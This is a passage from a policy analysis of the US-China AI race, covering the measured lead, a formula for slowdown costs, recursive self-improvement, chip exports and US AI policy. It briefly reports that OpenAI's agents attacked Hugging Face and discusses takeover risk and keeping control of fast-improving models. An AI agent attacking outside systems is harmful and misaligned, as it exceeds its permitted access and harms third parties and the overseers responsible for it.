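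The US government measures the lead itself through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. The Action Plan directs CAISI to evaluate frontier models from China. CAISI tests models on hacking, software engineering, science and mathematics, then uses a statistical method called item response theory to estimate how hard each task is and how able each model is. A model that scores 400 points higher than another has ten times the odds of solving a given task. CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and put it about eight months behind the frontier.

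In June the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found it similar overall to GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier. It matched Anthropic's Opus 4.6, then four months old, in hacking. Z.ai had placed the model's coding ability between Opus 4.7's and Opus 4.8's, but CAISI found it significantly weaker than Opus 4.6 on a software test that CAISI had written and kept private, so that no developer could have trained on the answers.

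The measured gap can almost disappear, depending on the test. On GPQA Diamond, a public set of graduate-level science questions, GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.8 both answered about 91% correctly. A test can no longer distinguish between models when nearly all of them do well on it. On the private software test, in which a model rewrites a program in another language, GLM-5.2 scored 42%, Opus 4.8 61% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 78%.

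Estimates that express the gap as a percentage call for caution. They don't convert directly into months, because a few points on a nearly solved test can represent a great deal of work or very little. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) concluded that the gap between the top American and Chinese models had "closed almost completely", but warned of growing doubts about the reliability of benchmarks. The top American model led by 2.7% in March, according to Business Today (2026). *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports that Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at 6% in June, down from 9% in May and an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year. In October, the state-run China Daily put it at about 3% in *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026).

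### Kimi K3 and the trouble with snapshots

Estimates of the American lead diverged in July 2026, when Moonshot released Kimi K3. The model beat the newest Anthropic and OpenAI models in one evaluator's tests of front-end coding (building the parts of a website that users see). Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) said the model upset policymakers who had taken comfort in a lead of 6–12 months. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute wrote that China had caught up, according to Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S.* The newsletter Interconnects suggested that the gap had shrunk from 6–9 months to perhaps 3–5. In *On Kimi K3*, thezvi thought the model was at least four months behind and more likely six.

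Kimi K3 beat Opus 4.8 on 30 of the 35 benchmarks for which Moonshot published results, but it beat Anthropic's newer Claude Fable 5 on only 12 (scaling01, *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, 2026). *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint test by the British and American government institutes, found the model significantly worse at hacking than the latest frontier models.

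By mid-September, Kimi K3 had dropped from third to ninth in the ranking by the testing company Artificial Analysis because American companies had released new models. ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026) quotes Samm Sacks of Johns Hopkins University calling the gap "narrow and fragile". The measured gap shrinks when a strong Chinese model appears and widens with each American release, so an estimate made on the day of either can be misleading.

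Later estimates are close to the long-run average. *In A.I. Race, U.S. Models Have the Edge* (Volz and Metz, 2026), published in The New York Times on 23 September, reported that Western experts generally put the lead at around six months. *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026), published in late November, reported that Chinese models might fall up to nine months behind. Sacks's estimate of six to nine months is therefore reasonable, if slightly high.

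Even one set of test results can give two different estimates of the lead in months. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, and by eight points on Epoch's index. The strongest open-weight models are mostly Chinese, so this is an imperfect comparison of China with the United States. At 14 points a year, gaining eight points would take almost seven months. The figures can differ because the frontier moves in jumps. A model may match one released four months earlier just as a newer model moves far ahead. The seven-month figure is more useful for judging a slowdown because it measures how much progress the follower still has to make.

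### Unreleased models and chips

All these comparisons use models that outsiders can test. American companies also keep stronger models for internal use, sometimes for months, and the American lead in those models could be longer.

The forum thread *It seems to me that the gap between US and Chinese models* estimates the American lead at about six months when unreleased models are counted. Release dates alone suggested a gap of two months or less, because Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 came out in April 2026 and slightly outscored Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released in February. But Anthropic already had its more capable Mythos model in February, whereas Moonshot had probably finished Kimi K2.6 no more than a couple of weeks before releasing it. The guess about Moonshot is the weakest part of the estimate, since Chinese companies may also hold models back.

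A rule that only delays releases would shrink the American lead in released models but not in internal ones, because companies could go on training. That would protect the American position but do little to reduce the risk of an accident inside a laboratory, where OpenAI's agents were when they attacked Hugging Face.

A country can be six months behind in models and years behind in the chips it makes, if it buys or smuggles foreign chips, uses its own more efficiently or learns from other people's models. Volz and Metz call chips America's one undeniable advantage. China's lag in chips affects how quickly it can train its next models and how many copies it can run. That lag would not vanish if American companies trained more slowly for a year. If the United States fell behind in models, it would still have better chips to help it catch up.

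### A formula for the cost of a slowdown

A simple formula shows how a slowdown would change the lead. The examples are illustrations, not forecasts.

New lead = *L* + *sT* − *cT*

*L* is the American lead when the slowdown starts, in months of progress at the normal pace, and *T* is the length of the slowdown in months. American and Chinese speeds during the slowdown are *s* and *c*, as fractions of the normal pace. The Americans therefore make *sT* months' worth of progress during the slowdown, and the Chinese make *cT*.

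The middle of Sacks's latest range for the American lead is 7.5 months. Starting from that lead, if American companies work at half speed for six months while Chinese companies carry on as before, the lead falls to 4.5 months (7.5 + 3 − 6). If Chinese progress partly depends on copying American models and drops to 70% of normal during the same slowdown, the lead falls only to 6.3 months. If American companies stop completely for a year and Chinese companies do not slow down, the United States ends up 4.5 months behind.

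| American speed (*s*) | Length in months (*T*) | New lead if *c* = 1 | New lead if *c* = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half (0.5) | 6 | 4.5 | 6.3 |
| Half (0.5) | 24 | −4.5 | 2.7 |
| Full stop (0) | 12 | −4.5 | −0.9 |

How much of the American lead would remain after a slowdown depends as much on the starting lead as on the policy. Six months at half speed would shorten the lead by three months if China kept its normal pace. A four-month lead, the middle of the Interconnects range, would shrink to one month, and a nine-month lead would shrink to six.

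The table also shows a limit on any slowdown the United States undertakes alone. If China keeps its normal pace, each month of American delay shortens the lead by a month. Half speed for two years and a full stop for one year both delay progress by 12 months, leaving the United States 4.5 months behind. Amodei hoped to gain an extra year or two, but he also wanted democracies to stay ahead. With a lead of 7.5 months, both are possible only if Chinese progress slows as well. This is the best numerical support for Washington's position, and it holds even if the risks are real.

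This is an argument against a long slowdown by the US alone. A few months at half speed would use up only part of the lead. If China slowed to the same degree, *c* would equal *s* and the lead would not change, however long the slowdown lasted. Superville and Tang report that Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic over his fears about AI, argued for such "mutual slowing".

### How much Chinese progress depends on American models

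The value of *c* is the hardest to establish. Much of the debate about it concerns distillation, in which a developer sends a stronger model a large number of questions and trains its own model to produce similar answers. This costs far less than developing the same abilities from scratch. If Chinese companies rely on it heavily, they will have less to copy once American companies slow down.

The US government has accused Chinese developers of "industrial-scale distillation", according to ABC News. China denies it, according to The Straits Times' *AI rivalry hangs over Trump-Xi talks* (2026). thezvi judged Kimi K3 "somewhat distilled", and The Decoder suggested that distillation might explain the model's weak results in hacking. That would make sense if American models refuse many questions about hacking, because a copy cannot learn from answers the original does not give. In November, Ahmed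 listed both a crackdown on distillation and export controls among the pressures on Chinese laboratories, so even if the gap widened, that would not show how much distillation had contributed.

The history of the gap also suggests that Chinese progress depends to some extent on American progress. Epoch AI found that the top scores on its index began to rise 90% faster in April 2024. Chinese companies would have fallen steadily further behind if they had kept to their old pace. But the British institute's estimate of the lag for open-weight models, reported by The Decoder, fell from 6–10 months at the start of 2025 to 4–7 months, so Chinese developers sped up too. They may have copied American models, or they may have used published research to build their own reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering.

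Several facts suggest that Chinese companies are making real progress of their own. GLM-5.2 reached the top of a global ranking for agentic coding, in which a model carries out programming tasks on its own, and Bloomberg Intelligence credits Chinese companies with a leaner approach that gets more out of limited chips. Kimi K3 also beat Claude Fable 5 on 12 benchmarks, which would be surprising if it were merely a copy, though Moonshot chose the benchmarks and thezvi thinks the model's scores overstate its ability.

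Even a Chinese company that depends on copying American models would not slow down immediately, because existing models would remain available and a company six months behind would still have about six months of progress to copy. Chinese speed might stay near normal until most of the gap had closed. A value of 0.7 for *c* is therefore less plausible for a six-month slowdown than for a two-year one, unless American companies also cut off access to the models they already sell. *c* could even exceed 1 if the Chinese government saw an American slowdown as an opportunity and spent more.

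### What recursive self-improvement does to the sum

The formula treats a month of normal progress as a fixed unit, but the frontier moved almost twice as fast after April 2024 as before. A six-month lead in 2026 is therefore a much larger difference in capability than a six-month lead in 2023. Commenting on Kimi K3, thezvi wrote that "the months are denser now". Recursive self-improvement could further increase the progress made in each month.

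The strongest evidence that this has begun comes from METR, an independent evaluator to which Anthropic gave access to internal data. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It thought most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. METR also said Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration. On 10 November, Anthropic announced in a securities filing that it had reached its safety policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones.

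Google DeepMind had reported the opposite about itself a month earlier. According to Decrypt's article *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, AI wrote most of the company's production code, but its internal capability index kept rising at a steady rate. About 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. One recent model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which Google DeepMind attributed to more computing power and organisational investment. However, in an interview at the end of November, reported by The News International, the laboratory's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains.

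Both findings can be true, because METR looked at a different company and at well-specified tasks, where progress is easy to check and AI is likely to help most. Because METR was an outside evaluator and Google DeepMind assessed itself with its own index, METR's result deserves more weight as evidence that acceleration is possible, but it does not show that the whole industry has doubled its speed.

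Suppose that American companies have doubled their pace and Chinese companies have not. Measured in months of progress at the old pace, *s* is now 2 and *c* is 1. Without a slowdown, a 7.5-month lead grows to 13.5 months in half a year. If the Americans halve their speed for those six months, returning to their old pace, the lead stays at 7.5 months. The slowdown therefore leaves the lead six months shorter than it would otherwise have been, whereas halving the old pace would have left it three months shorter.

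Anyone who thinks the first country to automate AI research will gain a permanent lead would see this as the worst possible moment to slow down. Each month would then matter even more than it did when Sacks said "every month counts" in June 2026. But the same numbers support Amodei's position. At double speed, a year's worth of new capabilities arrives in six months, so researchers have half as long to test each one. Slowing down restores that time and, in this example, leaves the United States exactly as far ahead as it was. The two sides disagree about whether the government should keep the existing lead or enlarge it as quickly as possible, and about how likely a much faster developer is to keep control of its models.

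The example becomes an argument against a slowdown if China automates its research too. If Chinese companies doubled their speed while American companies were held to their old pace, the lead would shrink from 7.5 months to 1.5 in half a year. Automated research takes a great deal of computing power, which would hold Chinese companies back, but they might learn the methods from American ones. Anthropic evidently considers this a danger. It redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that publishing it could speed up other developers.

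## Computing power: data centres, electricity and chip exports

Officials in Washington treat computing power as the foundation of the American lead in AI, mainly because it is hard to copy. Chinese companies can learn from American research papers and train on an American model's answers, but they cannot get a data centre over the internet.

Developers need compute to train models. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the compute used to train the most notable models had grown 4.1-fold a year since 2010. Companies kept paying for that growth because larger training runs kept producing stronger models. Compute also limits research, because engineers try out ideas on small models before risking an expensive run, and a company with more chips can test more ideas. Once AI systems do much of the research themselves, the number of chips a company has will also determine how many AI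 researchers it can run.

Serving customers also takes compute, because a model uses chips for every answer it gives, and an agent that works for hours uses far more than a chatbot. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the leading laboratories were still using less than half of the world's AI compute in May 2026.

### How much each country has

Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates from customs records that 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, including the chips China makes itself. *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, which counted known large machines, put the US share at about 75% and China's at 15% in early 2025. China's share is lower if chips are counted by owner. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5% at the end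 of 2025, not counting smuggled chips.

Chinese developers can probably use more compute than these figures suggest. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats data on Chinese systems as a lower bound because so little is known about the country's computing infrastructure. Chinese companies also rent chips in other countries, and a count by location leaves those chips out of China's total.

Trade statistics show signs of smuggling. In 2024–25 China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million "H100-equivalents" into China by the end of 2025. (One H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip.) The middle estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's total, which implies that China had roughly two million, compared with around 20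 million worldwide by May 2026. *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) also counts chips that Chinese companies rent abroad and concludes that smuggled and rented chips together probably make up almost half of China's AI compute.

China cannot easily replace these chips with its own. Epoch AI expects Huawei, China's leading chipmaker, to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps only 1% by 2028 if it cannot buy foreign memory chips. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has an estimated 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

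Yet an American advantage of about seven to one in compute has produced a lead of only six to nine months in models. Computing capacity grew by a factor of 2.6 in the latest year measured by Epoch AI's *AI chips*, and at that rate it takes about two years to grow sevenfold. If model quality depended only on a country's total compute, Chinese models would be about two years behind. The gap is smaller partly because most American chips do not train frontier models, and partly because of copying. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* argues that a model's quality depends mainly on compute, but adds that the other country soon picks up or steals most advances in training methods. The American advantage in chips would therefore matter more if companies protected their methods better.

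### What Washington has done to get more built

The infrastructure pillar of the Action Plan sets out policy but did not itself change any law. On 23 July 2025, the day the plan came out, Trump signed Executive Order 14318, *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure*. The order covers AI data centres that need more than 100 megawatts of new electricity, about as much as 80,000 American homes use. Projects costing at least $500 million can also qualify, according to Building Design+Construction's *Trump executive order aimed at speeding up data center construction*.

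President Trump's order on data centre permitting requires federal agencies to use their existing powers to issue permits faster. *President Trump Orders Expedited Permitting for Data Centers*, from the Sabin Center for Climate Change Law, explains that agencies must encourage construction with loans, loan guarantees, grants, tax incentives and agreements to buy a project's output. The order also tells agencies to exempt more kinds of project from full environmental review. These measures help developers that need a federal permit, federal land or federal money. A data centre on private land mostly needs zoning approval from a county or city and a connection from the local utility, and the order cannot compel either.

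The order also opened federal land to data centres. The next day the Energy Department chose four sites from a list of 16 it had published in April: Idaho National Laboratory, Oak Ridge in Tennessee, Paducah in Kentucky and Savannah River in South Carolina. These sites have room and good power connections, but developers still had to bid for them, raise money and build, so the sites can't have added much to the American total so far.

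On electricity, the plan called for keeping existing power stations open, getting more out of the grid, and building new sources such as nuclear and geothermal plants. The Energy Department used emergency powers to keep the J.H. Campbell coal plant in Michigan running past its planned closure in May 2025. In October 2025 Energy Secretary Chris Wright asked the federal energy regulator to write rules for connecting very large users to the transmission grid. Trump has also set a goal of quadrupling nuclear capacity by 2050, but new reactors take so long to build that they will supply little power to data centres in the next few years.

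Trump announced Stargate at the White House on 21 January 2025 with the heads of OpenAI, SoftBank and Oracle. The private venture planned to invest $500 billion in American data centres over four years. The government did not promise any of the money, but Trump said he would use emergency declarations to help the project get electricity. By September 2025 OpenAI was running its first workloads at a site in Abilene, Texas, and had announced five more sites, which brought the total planned capacity to nearly 7 gigawatts.

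These measures have had no obvious effect on the rate of growth. Emberson found in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that total capacity had grown by a factor of about 3.3 a year since 2022, so the boom was under way before Trump returned to office. The computing power of the chips sold each quarter surged in 2023 and has grown more slowly since 2024, by a factor of about 2.5 a year. Construction might have slowed further without federal help, but private investment is the main cause of the boom. Epoch AI puts the capital spending behind it at hundreds of billions of dollars a year.

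### What limits construction

Electricity is the hardest limit to overcome with money alone, because companies can order chips faster than utilities can build power stations and transmission lines. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* projected that, if past trends continued, the leading machine of 2030 would contain two million chips, cost $200 billion and need 9 gigawatts of power, 90 times the 100-megawatt threshold in Trump's permitting order.

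Chips are another bottleneck because demand still exceeds supply, according to Epoch AI. AI chips need large amounts of fast memory, so a memory shortage can hold up production, as it may at Huawei. Very few factories make the processors. Stanford HAI notes that one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip, though it has begun production in the United States.

Many communities object to data centres because of their electricity demand and effect on utility bills. At the signing of the September accord, Trump again backed rapid expansion and said technology companies would make communities "happy" about it through "massive contributions", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). These contributions may persuade some towns to accept data centres, but they do not relieve the electricity shortage.

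### Chip exports, from the diffusion rule to the remote-access rule

A policy of staying ahead in computing power also involves limiting how much China gets. The United States first restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022 and tightened the rules in later years.

Biden's officials went much further in January 2025, days before he left office. Their AI Diffusion Rule would have set up a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips, with countries sorted into tiers, and new controls on the trained parameters of some models. American companies and allied governments protested. In May 2025 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security said it would not enforce the rule and would replace it. The bureau did not formally repeal most of it until November 2026, and in the meantime companies could not be sure which parts still applied, according to Morrison Foerster's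 *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

Policy on chip sales to China changed direction several times. In April 2025 the Trump administration halted sales of the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with US export limits, and three months later it allowed them again (Becher, *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*). Later that year, after a summit with Chinese President Xi Jinping, Trump said he would allow sales of the H200, a much more powerful chip used to train and run advanced models.

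In January 2026 the bureau began to consider H200 applications case by case, subject to security conditions. TSMC makes the chips in Taiwan, so Nvidia had to bring them into the United States, where the government collected a 25% tariff, before shipping them to China. The US government approved ten Chinese buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people who said the bureau's head, Jeffrey Kessler, had pressed his staff to approve sales faster.

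Beijing then became the main obstacle. Li (2026), in *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal*, reported in July that hardly any chips had arrived. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reported that the first deliveries came in August and that each buyer had to keep most of its allowance, thought to be up to 100,000 chips, outside mainland China. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October. But in early November about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports.

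American policy tightened in November. On 17 November Colette Kress, who was temporarily running Nvidia, told investors that the company had stopped shipping licensed chips to China. She did not say why, or whether sales would resume. She was standing in for Jensen Huang, who had lobbied for the H200 sales. He had resigned but was back in charge by early December.

A new export rule took effect two days later. The BIS (2026) announcement says the Treasury and the National Security Council directed it. The rule requires a licence to supply chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if the supplier knows the centre will provide "significant" computing power to companies based in China. It also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where officials saw a high risk of diversion. American-owned buyers in those five countries are exempt.

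"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works with. An H100 scores almost 16,000, so the threshold is about 760 H100s, in one data centre or in several linked ones. Data centres already above the threshold have 90 days to get a licence. The rule still leaves gaps. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) points out that Chinese companies can legally build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad.

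At the start of December, the January policy on H200 licences was still in place, but Nvidia was not using it. Chinese companies could still apply to rent larger amounts of compute abroad, and smuggled chips were still reaching China. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026) traced several smuggling routes, including purchases by universities and shipments through South-East Asia.

### Whether sales protect the lead or give it away

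Supporters of chip sales also say they want to beat China. When critics attacked the administration's approach in October 2025, Sacks replied, "I consider myself to be a China hawk," according to Bloomberg's *Trump’s AI Czar David Sacks Rebuffs Criticism of China Stance* (2025). Supporters argue that Chinese companies will get chips from somewhere. If they buy from Nvidia, they keep writing software for American hardware, Nvidia earns money for research, and Huawei loses the customers it needs to improve. Washington can also still cut them off later. Supporters say a ban would force China to become self-sufficient sooner. Huang told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in April 2026 that conceding the Chinese market was "a disservice to our country", according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026).

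Opponents reply that Huawei is short of factories, not customers. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, argues that export controls keep the best manufacturing equipment out of China, so Huawei and other Chinese companies cannot make AI chips at scale. It adds that Beijing can create demand for Chinese chips at any time by restricting American ones, so American sales do little to hold Huawei back. Meanwhile, each American chip sold adds to Chinese laboratories' computing power.

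Events in 2026 mostly support the opponents. Beijing held back H200s that Chinese companies wanted, which is evidence against the idea that sales would keep China dependent. However, a government less determined to be self-sufficient might have let the companies buy them. A ban also does not keep chips out altogether. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that more than 450,000 advanced chips were smuggled in 2024 and 2025, while the ban was in force.

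*Recursive Self-Denial*, a December 2026 paper from the research firm Rhodium Group, models both policies. In one scenario, Washington lets Chinese companies rent American computing power through the big US cloud companies. In the other, it withdraws the H200 licences and enforces strict controls on rentals and smuggling. The table shows how many times more compute the United States would have than Chinese companies could use.

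| Policy | 2027 | 2030, if Chinese chip production stays weak | 2030, if it expands well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rent compute to China | 7 times | 5 times | 3 times |
| Strict controls | 12 times | 17 times | 5 times |

The main argument of supporters of trade is that strict controls push China into expanding its own production, while a more open policy keeps that production weak. If so, the model projects a five-to-one American advantage in 2030 under either policy. In every other comparison, strict controls leave the United States further ahead. The model leaves out the revenue that American companies would lose and any Chinese retaliation.

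The dispute matters for a slowdown because compute helps determine how fast China advances while American companies hold back. This is why Amodei, in his second essay on pacing, asked for coordination with China while "holding the line on export controls". Officials who reject a slowdown because it would help China, and then license chips for Chinese laboratories, are giving away some of the advantage they say they are protecting. They could answer that the H200 is an older chip and that few have been sold so far, but the 600,000 chips waiting in Hong Kong equal more than a quarter of China's estimated total at the end of 2025, even if each counts as no more than one H100.

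### Compute as a brake

Compute is also the most practical place to enforce a slowdown. A few companies own most AI chips, and the chips sit in large buildings that draw a great deal of power. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. A regulator that could inspect those five companies and a few laboratories would cover most frontier AI development.

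A slowdown law could go further than Biden's reporting rule and forbid training runs above a certain amount of compute, or require a licence for them. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* describes such thresholds as imperfect but among the best tools available for identifying models that may be dangerous. Developers can estimate how much compute a run will need before it starts, so the government can step in before the model exists. However, training methods improve every year, so a fixed limit would allow steadily stronger models. Developers can also make a finished model more capable with further training or by giving it longer to reason.

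Anthropic put off the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November 2026 to January 2027, according to Parekh. It also now waits 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

Another approach is to control what companies do with their chips. *How to pace the US frontier*, from AI Futures Project, a group that publishes forecasts of AI development, suggests requiring companies to spend at least 70% of their compute on serving outside customers and 25% on safety research, leaving at most 5% for making models more capable. Auditors with the same access as employees would check the figures. Because safety research is hard to distinguish from capabilities research, companies would have to publish nearly everything they did with the safety share. A company that used that share to improve its models'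 capabilities would therefore help its rivals too. In an emergency, the government could raise the share for customers to 100%, which would stop frontier training while letting companies continue to earn money.

The group believes the government could impose a basic version of its proposal almost immediately. It also points out that officials would find it harder to target a company they disliked with a compute rule, which applies equally to every frontier company, than with a rule based on their own judgement of risk. Its main criticism of its own proposal is that fixed shares would provide most of the extra time while models are still fairly weak, when time is least valuable. Companies might also get around the rule, for instance by stockpiling training data before it took effect.

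The government could also limit the supply of compute by restricting new data centres. Large construction projects are easy to see, but the restrictions would work slowly because existing chips, equivalent to about 20 million H100s, would keep running, and companies could use more of them for training. The restrictions would also affect every other use of AI, including many that carry no risk of a takeover.

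Building as many data centres as possible makes all of these limits harder to use. Suppose a company spends half its compute on making models more capable, and a new law cuts that share to 5%. The compute it spends on this work falls by nine-tenths, but if its total compute keeps growing 2.6 times a year, it can legally return to the original amount in about two and a half years. To keep the limit equally tight, the government would have to lower the percentage repeatedly or set an absolute cap. An absolute cap would be much harder to pass after companies had spent hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres that they could no longer fully use as intended.

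The two policies can coexist. New data centres could serve customers or run safety research, and a larger American advantage in compute would make a slowdown less risky. But chips can quickly be switched from one purpose to another. AI Futures Project calls computing power that a slowdown keeps away from frontier research "dry tinder", because if the limits collapsed, companies could immediately use all of it to build stronger models. It sees this mainly as a danger of long international agreements. The more data centres the United States builds before such an agreement, the faster AI could advance if the agreement failed.

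## Models and commercial use: research, exports and adoption

The Trump administration wants American companies to build the best models and businesses, government agencies and foreign countries to use them. Its official summary, *America's AI Action Plan*, gives use at least as much weight as capability, because "it is the uses of technology that create economic growth". A mandatory slowdown would directly limit only the building of new models. Its effect on adoption would depend on how much customers need the newest ones.

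### Deregulation, open models and safety research

The Action Plan's first proposal for better models is to remove rules. AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) reproduces the full text, which directs the White House science office to ask businesses and the public which federal regulations hold AI back, and the budget office to work with every agency to revise or repeal them. Officials are also to review Federal Trade Commission investigations that began under Biden, and to consider a state's AI laws when they award AI funding. The funding measure puts milder pressure on states than preemption, in which federal law displaces state law.

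These measures could do little to speed up frontier training, because hardly any federal rules restricted it. Trump had already revoked Biden's reporting requirement. The proposals matter more as a commitment not to write new rules, which would include a mandatory slowdown.

The plan also encourages open-weight models. Start-ups can adapt them without depending on one supplier, companies can run them on their own machines without sending sensitive data to anyone, and academics can study their parameters. The plan also says that open models could become global standards and so have "geostrategic value". It directs officials to encourage a market in which start-ups and academics can buy computing power without long contracts, give researchers more access to shared computers, and bring companies together to promote open models among smaller businesses. None of these measures would pay for training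 an open model that could compete near the frontier.

On safety, the plan acknowledges that "the inner workings of frontier AI systems are poorly understood" and that developers often cannot explain a model's output. The reason it gives for fixing this is that unpredictable systems are hard to use in defence and other work where lives are at stake. The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, is to run a programme on interpretability (working out how a model arrives at its outputs), control and robustness. Other agencies are to publish testing guidelines, build test sites, hold a hackathon and meet researchers at least twice a year.

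The actions under the first pillar's 15 headings are better evidence of the government's priorities than the order of the headings. Removing red tape is first, interpretability tenth and testing eleventh, but military adoption of AI, plainly a priority, is thirteenth. Agencies are to repeal rules that hinder AI, whereas safety gets research money, guidance and meetings, and no research finding would oblige a company to delay a model. Supporters of the plan can fairly reply that better tools for understanding and controlling models would reduce the risk of AI takeover, whatever the government's motive for funding them.

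### The Genesis Mission

The government's own research effort is the Genesis Mission, which *President Trump's AI Strategy and Action Plan* lists as an executive order of 24 November 2025. Trump put the Energy Department in charge of combining its laboratories' supercomputers with the government's scientific data. Researchers would use the platform to train scientific models and run AI agents that test hypotheses and automate experiments. The department had 270 days to try to demonstrate the platform on at least one scientific problem. In June 2026, Trump told the department to use the mission to develop AI for national-security work, with private companies as partners.

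In the Genesis Mission order, Trump compared the mission's urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission had made the same comparison a year earlier, but for a programme to build AGI. The Genesis Mission aims to use AI to produce more science, so a slowdown law could leave most of it unaffected. A model trained to predict how a material behaves, for example, is usually far from the frontier of general-purpose AI. If the mission's agents ran on commercial frontier models, a slowdown would take away some of the mission's benefit because those models would improve more slowly.

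### Selling the American AI stack abroad

Biden's officials had tried to protect the American lead mainly by restricting chip exports. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, saw Trump's plan as a marked change because it made spreading American technology abroad central to staying ahead. On the day the plan came out, Trump signed Executive Order 14320, which created a programme to export the whole American AI stack. Under Secretary of Commerce William Kimmitt later said that continued American leadership depended on such exports, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Department of Commerce Announces New American AI Exports Program Phase* (2026).

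Companies apply to the American AI Exports Program in consortia, each of which puts together a package of hardware, data systems, models, security and applications. If the Commerce Department designates the package, American officials present it to foreign buyers as a standing offer (International Trade Administration, *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia*, 2026). The law firm Pillsbury (2026) lists the other possible benefits as priority in export licensing and referrals for federal financing.

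The Commerce Department had received 78 applications to its AI export program by the deadline of 30 June 2026. David Fogel, a department official, said this was three times as many as expected, according to IANS's *US AI Export Program Sees 78 Applications in China Tech Race* (2026). He called the competition "a race America has to win". Officials warned that they had too few staff for the work.

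On 16 November the department named the first 33 consortia. By then it was calling AI "Super Intelligence", or SI, and had renamed the programme to match. *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (Stan, 2026) describes one of the packages. Salesforce, a business software company, offers AI agents that run on its own cloud and use both its own and other companies' models. From 30 November, companies could also apply for help with a single deal without offering the full stack.

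Designation adds a package to the government's offerings but does not guarantee a buyer, and the largest recent agreement was reached another way. On 23 November, the U.S. Department of Commerce agreed to authorise the export of up to 300,000 advanced chips to Qatar by the end of 2028, according to its *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026). Up to 100,000 can go to Qatar's national AI company, and the other 200,000 are for data centres that American companies run there. The department valued the deal at tens of billions of dollars. It presented the deal as a follow-up to an economic partnership of May 2025 and did not mention the export programme. The deal covers only chips, so it does not commit anyone in Qatar to using American models.

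Another official figure is even less informative about AI because it covers American exports of every kind. In October, the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Department of Commerce Shatters Records with $383 Billion in Advocacy Commercial Deals* (2026) credited government support with $383 billion in deals since Trump took office, over five times the total for the same period under Biden.

In *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026) warned in June that the programme could end up approving deals that companies would pursue anyway. Salesforce, for example, says its technology already supports government work in more than 30 countries, so it might have won its next foreign contract without help. It would show that the programme works if a country about to buy Chinese technology chose an American package because of the financing or the faster licence, but the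 programme is too new to have produced such a case.

### The government as a customer

The Action Plan told federal agencies to make a frontier model available to every employee whose work could benefit from it. On 5 June 2026, Trump set out a faster and more detailed policy for the military and the intelligence agencies in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). He wrote that earlier administrations had slowed AI adoption with bureaucracy and let agencies become dependent on single suppliers.

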